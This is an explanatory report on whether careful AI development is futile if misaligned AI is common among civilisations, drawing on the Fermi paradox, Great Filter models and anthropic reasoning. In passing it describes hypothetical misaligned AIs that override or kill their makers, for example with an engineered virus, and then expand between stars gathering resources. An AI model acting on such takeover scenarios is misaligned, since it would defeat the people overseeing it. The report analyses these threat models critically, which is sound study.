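# Does careful AI development matter if misaligned AI is common among civilisations?

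## The question and the argument that care is futile

A misaligned AI is one that can override the people who made it and pursues goals they would reject. Some researchers fear that such an AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. They usually recommend careful development, which means building AI with more safety work, testing, restraint or coordination than competition between developers would produce by itself.

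Some people argue that if most technological civilisations end up with misaligned AI, care on Earth cannot change how things turn out. The base rate is the share of civilisations at our stage that go on to produce misaligned AI. A civilisation is at our stage if it has roughly present human technology and has not spread beyond its home system. The question is whether a high base rate, if there is one, would make care on Earth pointless.

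### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

Speculation about other civilisations usually starts with a question from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The Milky Way holds some 200 to 400 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun. Even slow ships could settle the whole galaxy in perhaps 5 to 50 million years, a short time in geological terms. Yet nobody has found a trace of another civilisation, and this mismatch is called the Fermi paradox.

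In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used the paradox to ask about humanity's own prospects. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the universe: a suitable star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and a "colonization explosion" that spreads at close to the speed of light and visibly rebuilds what it reaches. He argued that none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has produced a civilisation that completed all nine, so at least one step must be far less likely than it looks. He called whatever makes the whole path so improbable the Great Filter.

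The Great Filter has to be enormous to explain why we see no other civilisations. Hanson's illustration has eleven hurdles: about nine hard biological steps, getting the right planet, and not destroying ourselves soon afterwards. If each hurdle lets through one candidate in a hundred on average, one in 10^22 clears them all, which is enough to explain what we see.

It matters for us whether the hard steps come before our present stage (an early filter) or after it (a late filter). If the filter is early, very few civilisations get as far as we have, and those that do may have decent prospects. If the early steps were easy, many civilisations have reached our stage and practically all of them failed to spread. Hanson therefore regarded evidence of extraterrestrial life as probably bad news. Fossils on Mars, if that life arose independently of Earth's, would suggest that the first steps are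 easy and make it more likely that the filter lies ahead of us.

Earth's history is a limited guide to how hard each evolutionary step was. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The person nearly always runs out of time. In the rare cases where all five locks open within the hour, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average, even though one is ten times harder than the other. Any species that looks back on its own evolution is like someone who opened all five locks. It can see that a step took a long time, and so was probably hard, but it can't tell how hard. Hanson guessed that biology accounts for most of the filter.

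In September 1996 a correspondent named Hara Ra suggested to Hanson that the Great Filter might lie ahead of us, and might have to do with whether AIs turn out benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems. Hanson answered in *Re: The Great Filter* (1996) that a filter ahead of us would leave humanity only a 1 in 10^20 chance of starting an expanding wave of colonies. More recently, Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses a paper in which the astronomer Michael Garrett explores advanced AI as a filter that limits the lifetime of any technological civilisation. Proposals like his are one source of the idea that misaligned AI might be the normal outcome.

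### The futility argument in three versions

The argument that care is futile runs as follows.

1. Many civilisations reach our stage.
2. Most of them go on to produce misaligned AI. (The base rate is high.)
3. If many civilisations reach our stage and most of them produce misaligned AI, then careful development on Earth makes no appreciable difference to how things turn out.
4. So careful development on Earth makes no appreciable difference.
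5. Careful development has costs: money, time, and benefits that arrive later than they might have.
6. So careful development is not worth its costs.

The argument is valid. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the universe, and hardly anyone would dispute premise 5. Premise 3 is unusual because people may find it plausible for any of three quite different reasons.

The odds version depends on the premise that our chance of producing misaligned AI equals the base rate. If 95 percent of civilisations at our stage produce it, then our chance is also 95 percent. Presumably some of the others saw the danger and took precautions, and the 95 percent already includes the results, so our precautions will do no better than theirs.

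In his 1996 message, Hanson took the first step of this argument, from "nobody has got through" to "our chance of getting through is tiny", but he drew the opposite practical conclusion. If the filter lies ahead, he wrote, people should become "obsessively focused" on finding and avoiding disasters, and in 1998 he repeated that a larger remaining filter calls for more care. The odds version of the argument depends little on premise 1, since a share can be high whether there are ten civilisations or ten billion.

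In the arrival version of the argument, a careless civilisation's AI will eventually reach us, however careful we are. This requires an expanding AI, meaning an AI (aligned or not) that spreads between stars and transforms what it reaches. This version depends on how many expanding AIs there are.

A commenter put this version briefly under *Astronomy, Astrobiology, and the Fermi Paradox I*, a post about stars and habitable planets. The *Astronomy* index on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, lists the post under the user name CellBioGuy and dates it 26 July 2015. The commenter asked, if AI is a significant risk and intelligent life is common, why "aren't we all paperclips already?" This refers to a standard example of misalignment, in which an AI given the goal of making paperclips turns all available matter into them. The commenter also suggested a rough calculation. It would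 use the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate how many civilisations exist, but only for the region of space and time from which an alien AI could arrive within about one human lifetime. It would then multiply the result by the chance that a civilisation builds such an AI.

A second commenter objected that this was just the ordinary Fermi paradox, because benevolent and murderous expansion would be equally visible. The first commenter replied that they meant an AI that goes on to convert the rest of the universe, and added that "It doesn't matter how safe you are about AI" if there are a million other civilisations and a non-trivial portion of them are careless.

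Taken alone, that line is the arrival version of the argument, but the commenter inferred from it that either AI is less dangerous than people fear or the filter is early, so that the million careless neighbours do not exist. Anyone who uses the line to argue against care has to reject both conclusions.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are a million other civilisations within range, and that each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing a misaligned expanding AI that gets here. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so an arrival is close to certain even if almost every civilisation is almost perfectly careful. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, applies the same reasoning to humanity's descendants. On this view, once they have spread across many star systems as independent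 actors, one of them will almost inevitably set off a disaster that ends the galaxy's civilisation, unless some very widespread system of governance prevents it.

A 2024 article in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, argued that the real existential risk may come from an extraterrestrial AI, against which humanity might be defenceless. It said that ours is almost vanishingly unlikely to be the only civilisation, given some two trillion galaxies of about 100 billion stars each. But the number of stars doesn't settle this by itself, because the chance of any one star producing a civilisation could be just as extremely small.

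According to the replacement version of the argument, care might save us, but it matters little whether it does, because other civilisations will settle the space we leave empty. This appeals mainly to people who measure the stakes by the far future, where nearly all the value, if there is any, would come from what someone eventually does with billions of galaxies.

The strength of this version of the argument depends on what the other settlers would do with the space. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* treats that as an open question on which there has been little progress. One reason to favour humanity is that, if there are no objective moral truths for everyone to converge on, our descendants are more likely than other civilisations to carry out our values. But advanced civilisations may converge on similar goals whatever their origins.

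The replacement version also has an internal tension. Under premise 2, most other civilisations have produced misaligned AI, so many of the replacement settlers would be AIs whose own makers would have rejected their goals. Defenders of this version need to show either that the minority who avoided misaligned AI would take most of the space, or that the misaligned majority would use it in ways that are not much worse by our standards.

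### Level, change and value

All three versions of the argument start from how often things go wrong and end with a conclusion about how much care is worth. That conclusion depends on three separate quantities.

The level is how likely catastrophe is. It takes one value, p₀, if developers build AI as competition dictates, and another, p₁, if they build it carefully. The change is the difference that care makes, p₀ − p₁. The value, V, is how much better things go if catastrophe does not happen. If care costs C, measured in the same units as V, then it is worth having when

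(p₀ − p₁) × V > C.

The level of risk does not appear in this formula by itself. If p₀ is 95 percent and p₁ is 75 percent, catastrophe is likely in both cases. But care has reduced the risk by twenty percentage points and raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe fivefold, from 5 percent to 25 percent.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that superintelligent AI will with high probability kill everyone if development continues on its current course. In the same passage, they add that it makes "an enormous difference" whether humanity rushes ahead or first takes the time to improve its understanding.

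A defender of futility can correctly answer that the pair of numbers shows only what is possible. Care cannot raise the chance of escape by more than a careful civilisation's total chance of escape, so the change can never exceed 1 − p₁. Suppose Hanson's conditional figure applies to careful civilisations, so that even they escape only once in 10^20 tries. Care then raises the chance of escape by at most one part in 10^20. Even if that is a thousandfold improvement on a careless civilisation's chances, the expected benefit is close to nothing unless V is correspondingly huge. A high risk without care leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a high risk with care leaves very little, so anyone who quotes a base rate needs to explain which kind of civilisation it describes.

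The three versions of the argument concern different terms. In the odds version, a figure for the level is supposed to show that the change is zero. In the arrival version, care may greatly reduce the risk from Earth's own AI but has little effect on the total risk, which includes AI from other civilisations. The replacement version leaves both probabilities unchanged and reduces V.

Every estimate of the base rate of misaligned AI among civilisations is an inference rather than a count of observed cases. Nobody has found another civilisation, and we don't yet know how AI will turn out on Earth. People infer the base rate from the lack of any detected sign of other civilisations, from arguments about how hard advanced AI is to control, and from disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence (chiefly the Self-Indication Assumption and the Self-Sampling Assumption).

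The number of civilisations is just as uncertain. Anders Sandberg argues in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, his summary of a paper with Toby Ord and Eric Drexler, that the lack of evidence for aliens looks paradoxical only to people who are overconfident about the factors in the Drake equation. Even with the optimistic estimates in the literature, their model gives a large probability that there is little or no alien life. If there is none, premise 1 is false, and the base rate can only describe what other civilisations would do if they existed.

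## What an empty sky says about misaligned AI

An AI that has overridden its makers has no obvious reason to stay on their planet. If misaligned AIs usually spread between the stars and rebuild what they reach, they should be far easier to notice than the civilisations that built them, so our failure to notice any is evidence that they rarely arise. That evidence is stronger the fewer of them it would take to fill the universe.

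### How few launches would fill the universe

The astronomer David Kipping (2026) worked this out in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* with about the simplest model possible. The paper is a preprint, submitted to the journal Astrobiology according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Its title refers to Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, who argued, in 1975 and 1980 respectively, that anyone who could send out self-copying probes would have filled the Milky Way long ago, so probably nobody in the Milky Way ever sent any. Kipping asks the same question about all galaxies.

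In his model a galaxy is either untouched or infected. An infected galaxy no longer produces observers like us, for whatever reason. The cause could be an expanding AI that takes the galaxy's stars apart or a swarm of mindless replicators. Infection is permanent, and it starts when something launches from inside the galaxy or a front arrives from another galaxy.

The model has three inputs. The spawn rate, λ, is the average number of launches an untouched galaxy produces per billion years. The propagation speed, u, is how fast each front moves outwards. The start time is how long after the Big Bang launches become possible.

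From these Kipping calculates X, the expected number of launches that could have infected a given galaxy by today. If launches are independent of one another, the chance that none of them has done so is exp(−X). The infected share of galaxies is therefore

f = 1 − exp(−X).

X has two parts. One covers launches inside the galaxy itself, and is just λ multiplied by the time since the start. The other covers launches elsewhere. For each past moment t′, let R(t′) be the distance that a front launched at that moment could have covered by now. Any galaxy within that distance of ours could have infected us. With n galaxies per unit of volume,

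X = λ(t − t_start) + λn ∫ (4π/3) R(t′)³ dt′,

where the integral runs from the start time to today. The expansion of the universe comes in through R. Galaxies used to be closer together, so a front that set off early passed more of them for each billion years of travel.

Kipping gives two values for the start time. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to go from a new planet to one with a technological species, and rocky planets existed by the time the universe was 2.8 billion years old. Adding these gives his cautious value of 7.3 billion years. He considers a start time of 4.5 billion years more realistic, because some planets are probably older than any found so far, and evolution was probably faster on some planets than on Earth.

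With a start at 4.5 billion years and fronts moving at a tenth of the speed of light, half of all galaxies are infected today if about one in a million has ever produced a launch, or one launch per 10^17 stars. If the fronts move at close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough, or one launch per 10^20 stars. The difference is a thousandfold because the formula cubes the front's speed, so a front ten times faster covers a thousand times the volume. The start time matters much less. Moving it to 7.3 billion years changes the slow-front figure from one in a million to one in 240,000.

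Kipping argues that a half-filled universe is at a tipping point and easily pushed past it, in response to the suggestion that we may just live in the untouched half. In the formula, X is proportional to λ, and it rises from 0.69 when half the galaxies are infected to 6.9 when 99.9 percent are. Ten times as many launches would therefore take the universe from half full to almost completely full. A factor of ten is tiny here, because estimates of how common civilisations are differ by many powers of ten.

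In the model, fronts move in every direction at one speed and never stop. Geoffrey Landis suggested in 1998 that settlement might instead percolate, the way water soaks unevenly through rock, and leave large dry pockets. Kipping grants that this could happen with settlers who need hospitable worlds, but he thinks differences between worlds matter less to machines. A commenter on the Centauri Dreams article raised the more basic objection that nobody knows whether a real machine could survive the trip between stars and copy itself accurately enough to keep going, and that calling the builders sufficiently advanced doesn't settle the question. This seems right. If such machines are physically impossible, an empty sky is no evidence about AI, and the rest of this section's reasoning doesn't apply.

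### A model fitted to our own date

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar picture from a different starting point. The paper calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it holds, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilisation takes it. The model also has three parameters, each estimated from data.

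The first is a power, n, which comes from the idea behind Hanson's five locks. Evolution has to get through several hard steps, each of which normally takes far longer than a planet lasts. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T rises as T to the power n, so with six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing a civilisation. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, so most civilisations ought to appear long after us. The paper calculates that more than 99 percent of advanced life should come after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

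Grabby civilisations would explain why we are so early. If they will take all the available space fairly soon, any civilisation that arises in empty space must do so before then.

The authors estimate the second parameter, how often grabby civilisations are born, by treating our own date as a typical birth date for one. The third is how fast they expand. At typical birth dates in the model, grabby civilisations already hold a third to a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we would see their territories as patches in the sky, most of them much larger than the full Moon. We see no patches, so the authors conclude that speeds below about a third of the speed of light are very unlikely. They estimate that grabby civilisations hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe today, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

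The 40 to 50 percent figure follows from the assumption that grabby civilisations exist and that our date is typical of theirs. Astronomers have not measured it. The data are also consistent with no civilisation ever expanding, in which case we are early for some other reason or by luck.

The hard-steps assumption has drawn the most criticism. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged it in 2025, and he built his own model without it partly for that reason. The evidence for n, the number of hard steps, is thin because it comes from one planet. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left in which complex life can survive, which suggests about 4 hard steps. Life appeared within about 0.4 billion years of Earth becoming habitable, which suggests about 12. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle value. If the true number is close to zero, their explanation loses much, though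 possibly not all, of its motivation. If planets around small stars stay habitable for trillions of years, and small stars are as good for life as large ones, humanity falls in the earliest 1 percent whatever n is.

The two models give different densities for expanding civilisations. In the grabby model, these civilisations appear late and have had less time to spread, so more of them fit into the universe. Both models still give a density of less than one per 100,000 galaxies.

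### What the sky limits is a product

Kipping's threshold applies to the number of launches per galaxy. That number is N × q, where N is the average number of civilisations at our stage that a galaxy has produced so far, and q is the share of them that go on to produce an expanding AI. If less than half the universe is full, N × q is below one in a million for slow fronts and below one in a billion for fronts near the speed of light.

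Any pair of values with a small enough product fits. Two cases show how far apart the possibilities are.

| What we suppose | What follows if fronts move at 0.1c | What follows if fronts move near light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Each galaxy has produced one civilisation at our stage | Fewer than 1 in 1 million yield an expanding AI | Fewer than 1 in 1 billion do |
| 90 percent of civilisations at our stage yield an expanding AI | Fewer than one such civilisation per 900,000 galaxies | Fewer than one per 900 million galaxies |

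An astronomer would see the same sky in both rows, even though expanding AI almost never happens in the first and is the normal result of reaching our stage in the second.

Hanson and colleagues make the same point with a ratio. For every civilisation that becomes grabby, suppose that R others don't. With their middle value for n, R has to exceed 10,000 before we should expect one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, and ten million before we should expect one to be active there now (if each lasts a million years). So anyone who hopes to find neighbours in the Milky Way has to believe that a civilisation like ours has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever expanding. One of them asked his Twitter followers about humanity's prospects. Their median answer corresponded to an R of about 2.5, and anyone that optimistic should expect the galaxy to be otherwise empty.

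The evidence has another gap, and it matters more for the futility argument. The factor q covers expanding AI of every kind, whereas the base rate covers only misaligned AI. Let b be the base rate, e₁ the share of misaligned AIs that expand, and e₂ the share of the remaining civilisations that yield an expanding AI which is aligned. Then

q = b × e₁ + (1 − b) × e₂.

If aligned and misaligned AIs are equally likely to expand, e₁ equals e₂ and b drops out of the equation, so observing the sky gives no information about the base rate. An AI that builds homes for its makers' descendants across a thousand galaxies stops new civilisations from arising there just as surely as one that builds paperclips.

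An empty sky is evidence about b only if misaligned AIs and other civilisations differ in how often they expand. If, to use invented figures, 90 percent of misaligned AIs expand and only 10 percent of other civilisations do, perhaps because careful people prefer not to settle other stars, then q is 0.18 when b is 10 percent and 0.82 when b is 90 percent. Launches are therefore between four and five times as common at the higher base rate. N could be off by a factor of a billion, so this difference has little effect on how empty we should expect the sky to be.

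The futility argument's first two premises are that many civilisations reach our stage and that most of them produce misaligned AI. Both are compatible with an empty sky if civilisations are spread extremely thinly or if misaligned AIs stay near where they were built. An empty sky is not compatible with the way people usually picture these premises, in which the galaxy is full of civilisations and most of them release an AI that consumes stars.

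### The argument that misaligned AI cannot be the filter

A LessWrong post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, used this to argue against AI as an explanation of the Fermi paradox. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", roughly what this report calls misaligned AI.) The post built on a remark by Hanson that some disaster may well lie ahead of us, but that it can't be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible". A misaligned AI that spreads through space is one of the things the Great Filter has to prevent, so it can't be the filter itself.

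If the filter lies ahead of us, most civilisations at our stage fail without releasing an expanding AI, so such an AI can't be the main danger. The more confident you are that an expanding misaligned AI is the main danger, the more you should believe that few civilisations ever reach our stage, and so that most of the filter is behind us.

The argument looks sound so far, but the post also suggests that an empty sky should substantially lower the share of existential risk we attribute to AI. That holds only for someone who already believes there are many civilisations. The post itself gives a counterexample, in which a planet might have a 1 in a googol (10^100) chance of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. A commenter therefore proposed narrowing the title to say that unfriendly AI can't be the *only* great filter.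 It could still be a second filter that destroys nearly every civilisation that gets past the first, so an empty sky doesn't refute the odds version of the futility argument.

The most interesting objection in the comments is that an AI expanding at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion. Hanson's remark assumes that we would see it before it got here. At 99.9 percent of light speed, an AI crossing the whole Milky Way would arrive about 100 years after its own light. From a billion light years away, the warning would last about a million years, which is still brief compared with the universe's age of 13.8 billion years. Almost every young civilisation would therefore see an empty sky whether expanding AI was rare or common, including those that an AI would later destroy. Hanson and his co-authors rely on the same effect when they infer that grabby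 civilisations expand fast.

Other commenters answered that this explains why we don't see anything, but not why we are here so late in the universe's history. If civilisations were common and their AIs spread at near light speed, the AIs would have taken all the empty space long ago, and nearly every civilisation that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do.

We can roughly estimate this with Kipping's formula. Suppose each galaxy produces one launch, on average, between his start date and today, and the fronts move at nearly the speed of light. Half of all galaxies would then be infected within tens of millions of years of the start date, and we appeared more than nine billion years after it. By now X would be around 700 million, and the chance that a given galaxy was still untouched would be about exp(−700,000,000), which is effectively zero.

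There are two ways to resist the counter-reply. First, launches might be bunched in time, because civilisations take so long to evolve that nearly all appear at about the same time. This happens in the grabby model, where our date isn't late. But even in that model each expanding civilisation ends up with at least about 100,000 galaxies, so bunching doesn't make our galaxy crowded. Second, one could argue that an infinite universe contains a few untouched pockets however full it is, and that we necessarily find ourselves in one. Whether this is a good answer depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, on which the Self-Sampling and Self-Indication Assumptions disagree.

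An August 2014 LessWrong post stated the remaining choice in its title, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. If an AI could easily settle the universe once built, then the filter, whatever stops civilisations from spreading, must act before they build one. If building one is also easy, we are nearly there, so the filter must be mostly behind us. Otherwise, such an AI is much harder to build than it appears, and civilisations at our stage usually fail or stagnate first. The systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2014, which makes the second option less plausible, though none can yet run an asteroid mine without people.

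### AI that destroys its makers and then stays put

Anyone who believes that civilisations are common and that a high proportion of them produce misaligned AI must explain the empty sky by supposing that these AIs destroy their civilisations and then don't spread. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, comes closest to defending this. He argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so every technical civilisation encounters superintelligent AI while still confined to one planet. That would limit a civilisation's lifetime, L, to perhaps 100 or 200 years.

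He then puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors (how fast stars form, how many have planets, how many planets are suitable) multiply to about 0.1 per year. He takes an optimistic 0.1 for the biological and social factors combined, while noting that biologists often suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. This gives about 0.01 × L civilisations sending out radio signals at any one time, or one or two in the galaxy, so few that it is unsurprising that radio searches have missed them.

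This explains why we detect no radio signals, but it makes the absence of expanding AI much harder to explain. A factor of 0.01 per year means the Milky Way produces a new technical civilisation every century. Since Kipping's start date, there would have been about 90 million in our galaxy alone. If other galaxies are similar, fewer than one civilisation in 90 trillion can have produced an expanding AI, even if the expansion is slow. Short-lived civilisations don't explain the absence, because an AI that outlives its makers can still expand.

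Garrett seems aware of the difficulty. He writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the whole galaxy, and he concludes by describing calamities that end the biological and post-biological civilisations together. He describes two mechanisms. In one, a superintelligent AI regards its makers as a nuisance and kills them, for example with an engineered virus, but the AI itself survives. In the other, rival groups hand their weapons to fast automated systems, a conflict escalates beyond what anyone intended, and a nuclear war destroys both the people and the machines. Only this second mechanism would end both civilisations, and it needs no misaligned AI, since the systems may do exactly what their owners built them to do. If it accounts for the silence, the base rate of misaligned AI could be very low.

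He doesn't conclude from this that careful AI development is futile. Although he doubts that regulation will work well, he urgently calls for it, along with settlements beyond Earth.

In a 2024 article for Scientific American, Martin Rees and Mario Livio gave another reason why the machines might stay at home. They argued that natural selection gave living things a drive to expand, and that the machines that come after us won't be products of natural selection, so they "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". Craig Walton, an Earth scientist, quotes them in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* and disagrees. He argues that selection works on anything that copies itself with errors, and that an AI spread across many stars can't avoid it. Messages between its parts would take years to arrive, and the parts would have to adapt to local materials, so they would soon differ. The variants that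 spread best would become the most common.

That reply works only once an AI has started to spread, and Rees and Livio could say that theirs never starts. Walton's other objection is better. He calls the scenario contrived, because it would be strange if every AI aggressive enough to eliminate its makers then had no interest in anything beyond their planet.

A misaligned AI could still stay at home. Commenters under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* discussed an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might wire everybody's brain for permanent pleasure and then have nothing left to do. Others replied that an AI which cares about its chance of success would still try to make sure of it. Such an AI would need few resources to send out probes for more and to guard against anything that might undo its work. Its designers would have to build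 in a reason not to, and a misaligned AI is one whose designers failed to build in what they wanted. Some misaligned AIs would presumably stay at home by accident, but it is hard to see why 999,999 out of a million would.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what a rational AI would do. Sergey Popov, an astrophysicist writing in the Russian newspaper Troitsky Variant in May, argued that societies will hand over strategic decisions to AI as they become too complex for people to manage. He argued that a rational AI would then see little point in a galactic empire, because the motives for building one are mostly prestige and romance. Such an AI isn't necessarily misaligned. It may well be giving its makers sound advice, in which case the empty sky has nothing to do with catastrophe.

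Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, accepts that a rational AI would have no use for empires but thinks it would still want backups, because a civilisation on one planet can lose everything at once. Copies of its knowledge around other stars would protect it, at what he estimates would be very little cost. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the galaxy's disc in ten million years, under a thousandth of the galaxy's age. His condition for sending backups is pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the programme's cost.

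The inequality overstates the value of backups because it assumes they remove the whole risk, and backups run by an AI offer no protection against that AI. But Ivliev's argument requires only that some civilisations find the idea attractive, and some still would even if his cost estimate were wrong by a factor of thousands.

The expansion he describes would be hard to see. He expects small machines that use little power and mostly leave living worlds alone. He cites an infrared search that used data from the WISE space telescope to look for galaxies whose inhabitants turn most of the starlight into waste heat. It found no obvious cases, but it would not have detected a scattering of dormant probes. The product bound does not rule out a universe full of such machines either, because it applies only to expansion that changes how galaxies look or prevents observers like us from arising.

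Ivliev thinks that if even one old civilisation had reached this level within range of us, we should expect some trace in or near the solar system. He thinks the simplest explanation for the lack of one is that no such civilisation arose, and he doesn't use the gap to argue for a crowded galaxy. (People have barely searched for small artefacts, so the lack of one is weak evidence.) He suggests that the hard part may be getting that far safely, and he lists AI alignment among the obstacles. His own argument counts against including alignment, because a misaligned AI that brings down a civilisation is still there afterwards, with the planet's industry available to it and the same reasons to make backups.

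### Everyone behaves alike, or nobody is there

If the universe is crowded, the accounts of Garrett, Rees and Livio, and Popov all require practically every civilisation to end the same way. Jason Wright and colleagues (2014) named this mistake the "monocultural fallacy". Kipping reports their view that any solution to the Fermi paradox that needs universal choices or behaviour is highly dubious. Ivliev makes the same objection to Popov, arguing that most civilisations might well decide against expanding, but a single exception could seed a large region within millions of years.

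The strength of this objection depends on how many civilisations there are. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) notes that it is easy to imagine two or three technological civilisations in a galaxy all destroying themselves or choosing not to expand, but that this is much less plausible with dozens. Suppose each civilisation independently has a 90 percent chance of never expanding. With three civilisations, the chance that none expands is 73 percent. With 36, it is about 2 percent. The same paper estimates that if each galaxy had one civilisation, perhaps 150 in the region it considers would have had enough time to reach Earth at least a billion years ago. With 150, the chance that none expands is about 1 in 7 million.

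That calculation depends heavily on civilisations acting independently, and someone who believes the universe is crowded can reasonably question this. A shared cause can make everyone behave alike without agreement. If physics makes interstellar machines impossible, nobody expands, and that explanation involves no fallacy. Garrett's account is partly of this kind, because AI might be easier to develop than space travel everywhere. But the shared cause has to stop the AIs as well as their makers. As one commenter put it in the discussion of unfriendly AI, this kind of explanation replaces a convergence among biological civilisations with a convergence among robotic ones. The arguments for expecting AIs to converge at all are mostly arguments that they will gather resources, which would make them spread.

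The other possibility is that there are few or no other civilisations, which would explain the empty sky without requiring any agreement between civilisations. In their 2018 paper, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gave this possibility a large probability even on optimistic estimates. A simplified example shows how the expected number of civilisations can be high when there are probably none. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that life starts easily and the observable universe contains 10,000 other civilisations, and a 90 percent chance that life starts so rarely that there are none. The expected number of other civilisations is then 1,000, even though we are most likely alone.

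The same kind of reasoning shows that an empty sky is stronger evidence that civilisations are rare than that they rarely produce an expanding AI. Suppose that before looking at the sky, you thought it equally likely that there was one civilisation at our stage per galaxy or fewer than one per billion galaxies. Suppose you also thought there was a 99 percent chance that most such civilisations produce an expanding AI, and a 1 percent chance that fewer than one in a billion do, because so small a share would require nearly all of them to behave alike. An empty sky rules out only the combination in which civilisations are common and usually produce an expanding AI. The probability that civilisations are common then falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent, while the probability that they almost never produce an expanding AI rises only from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

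This result depends on the starting figures, and someone already confident that interstellar machines are impossible would reach a different one. But our uncertainty about the origin of life spans a great many orders of magnitude, and it is hard to find a comparable reason to think that AIs almost never leave their home systems. For most people, then, an empty sky should count mainly against premise 1 of the futility argument and leave the base rate roughly unchanged. The Self-Indication Assumption counts in favour of premise 1, because it favours universes that contain many civilisations like ours.

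## How anthropic assumptions change the estimate

Some philosophers treat your existence in a civilisation at our stage as evidence about how many such civilisations there are. They disagree about how to use this evidence, and the resulting estimates differ by many powers of ten, both for how common civilisations are and for how likely one is to get past the dangers ahead.

### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

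Mark Xu's post *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, uses a thought experiment from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms and can't yet see its number.

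The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) weights each hypothesis in proportion to the number of people who would be in your situation if it were true. Suppose a fair coin toss puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. If you are in one of the rooms, SIA implies that you should be about 99 percent confident of tails. If you then learn that you are in room 7, the probability of tails returns to 50 percent, because exactly one person would be in that room either way.

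Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. If that class is everyone in the rooms, you have no evidence about the coin before you see your room number, so the probability of heads stays at 50 percent. A random person has a 1 in 10 chance of being in room 7 after heads but only a 1 in 1,000 chance after tails, so seeing that you are in room 7 should make you about 99 percent confident of heads.

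SSA requires a reference class but doesn't specify which one. The class could include only people in civilisations at our stage, or also their ancestors, or their descendants a million years later. SIA avoids this choice because it counts only observers you could be.

The best-known use of SSA is the Doomsday Argument, which uses birth order in place of room numbers. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Under SSA, being among the first 100 billion is much more likely if humanity dies out soon than if trillions of people are still to come, so SSA raises the probability that humanity dies out soon. SIA cancels this shift, as it did with the rooms, because it starts by giving the more populous future a higher probability, and a low birth number only removes that advantage.

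### The SIA doomsday argument

Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday*, a March 2010 blog post, that SIA is not reassuring once the Great Filter is taken into account, even though the previous point might make it look that way.

Let d be the chance that a given star produces a civilisation at our stage, and let s be the chance that such a civilisation goes on to spread visibly between the stars. We see nobody spreading, so d × s must be tiny. If the filter is early, d is tiny and s may be close to 1, while if it is late, d is fairly large and s is tiny. We would see the same sky either way, but a universe with a late filter contains far more civilisations at our stage. SIA weights each possibility in proportion to the number of such civilisations, so most of the probability moves to a filter in our future.

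In Xu's example, d × s is 10^-10 and you have no idea how to divide this between d and s. One way to express that ignorance is a log-uniform prior, which gives d a 10 percent chance of lying between 10^-10 and 10^-9, a 10 percent chance of lying between 10^-9 and 10^-8, and so on up to 1. SIA multiplies the probability of each value of d by d, so each range gets ten times the weight of the one below it.

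| | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that more than 1 star in 10 produces a civilisation at our stage | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that more than half the filter, in powers of ten, is behind us | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average chance that a civilisation at our stage spreads | 4.3% | 1 in 430 million |

Xu grants that this is slightly too simple. If one star in ten produced a civilisation, the Milky Way would have had tens of billions of them, and we would probably have noticed a neighbour. SIA therefore raises d only until an empty-looking galaxy becomes very unlikely. This correction changes the exact figures but not the direction of the effect.

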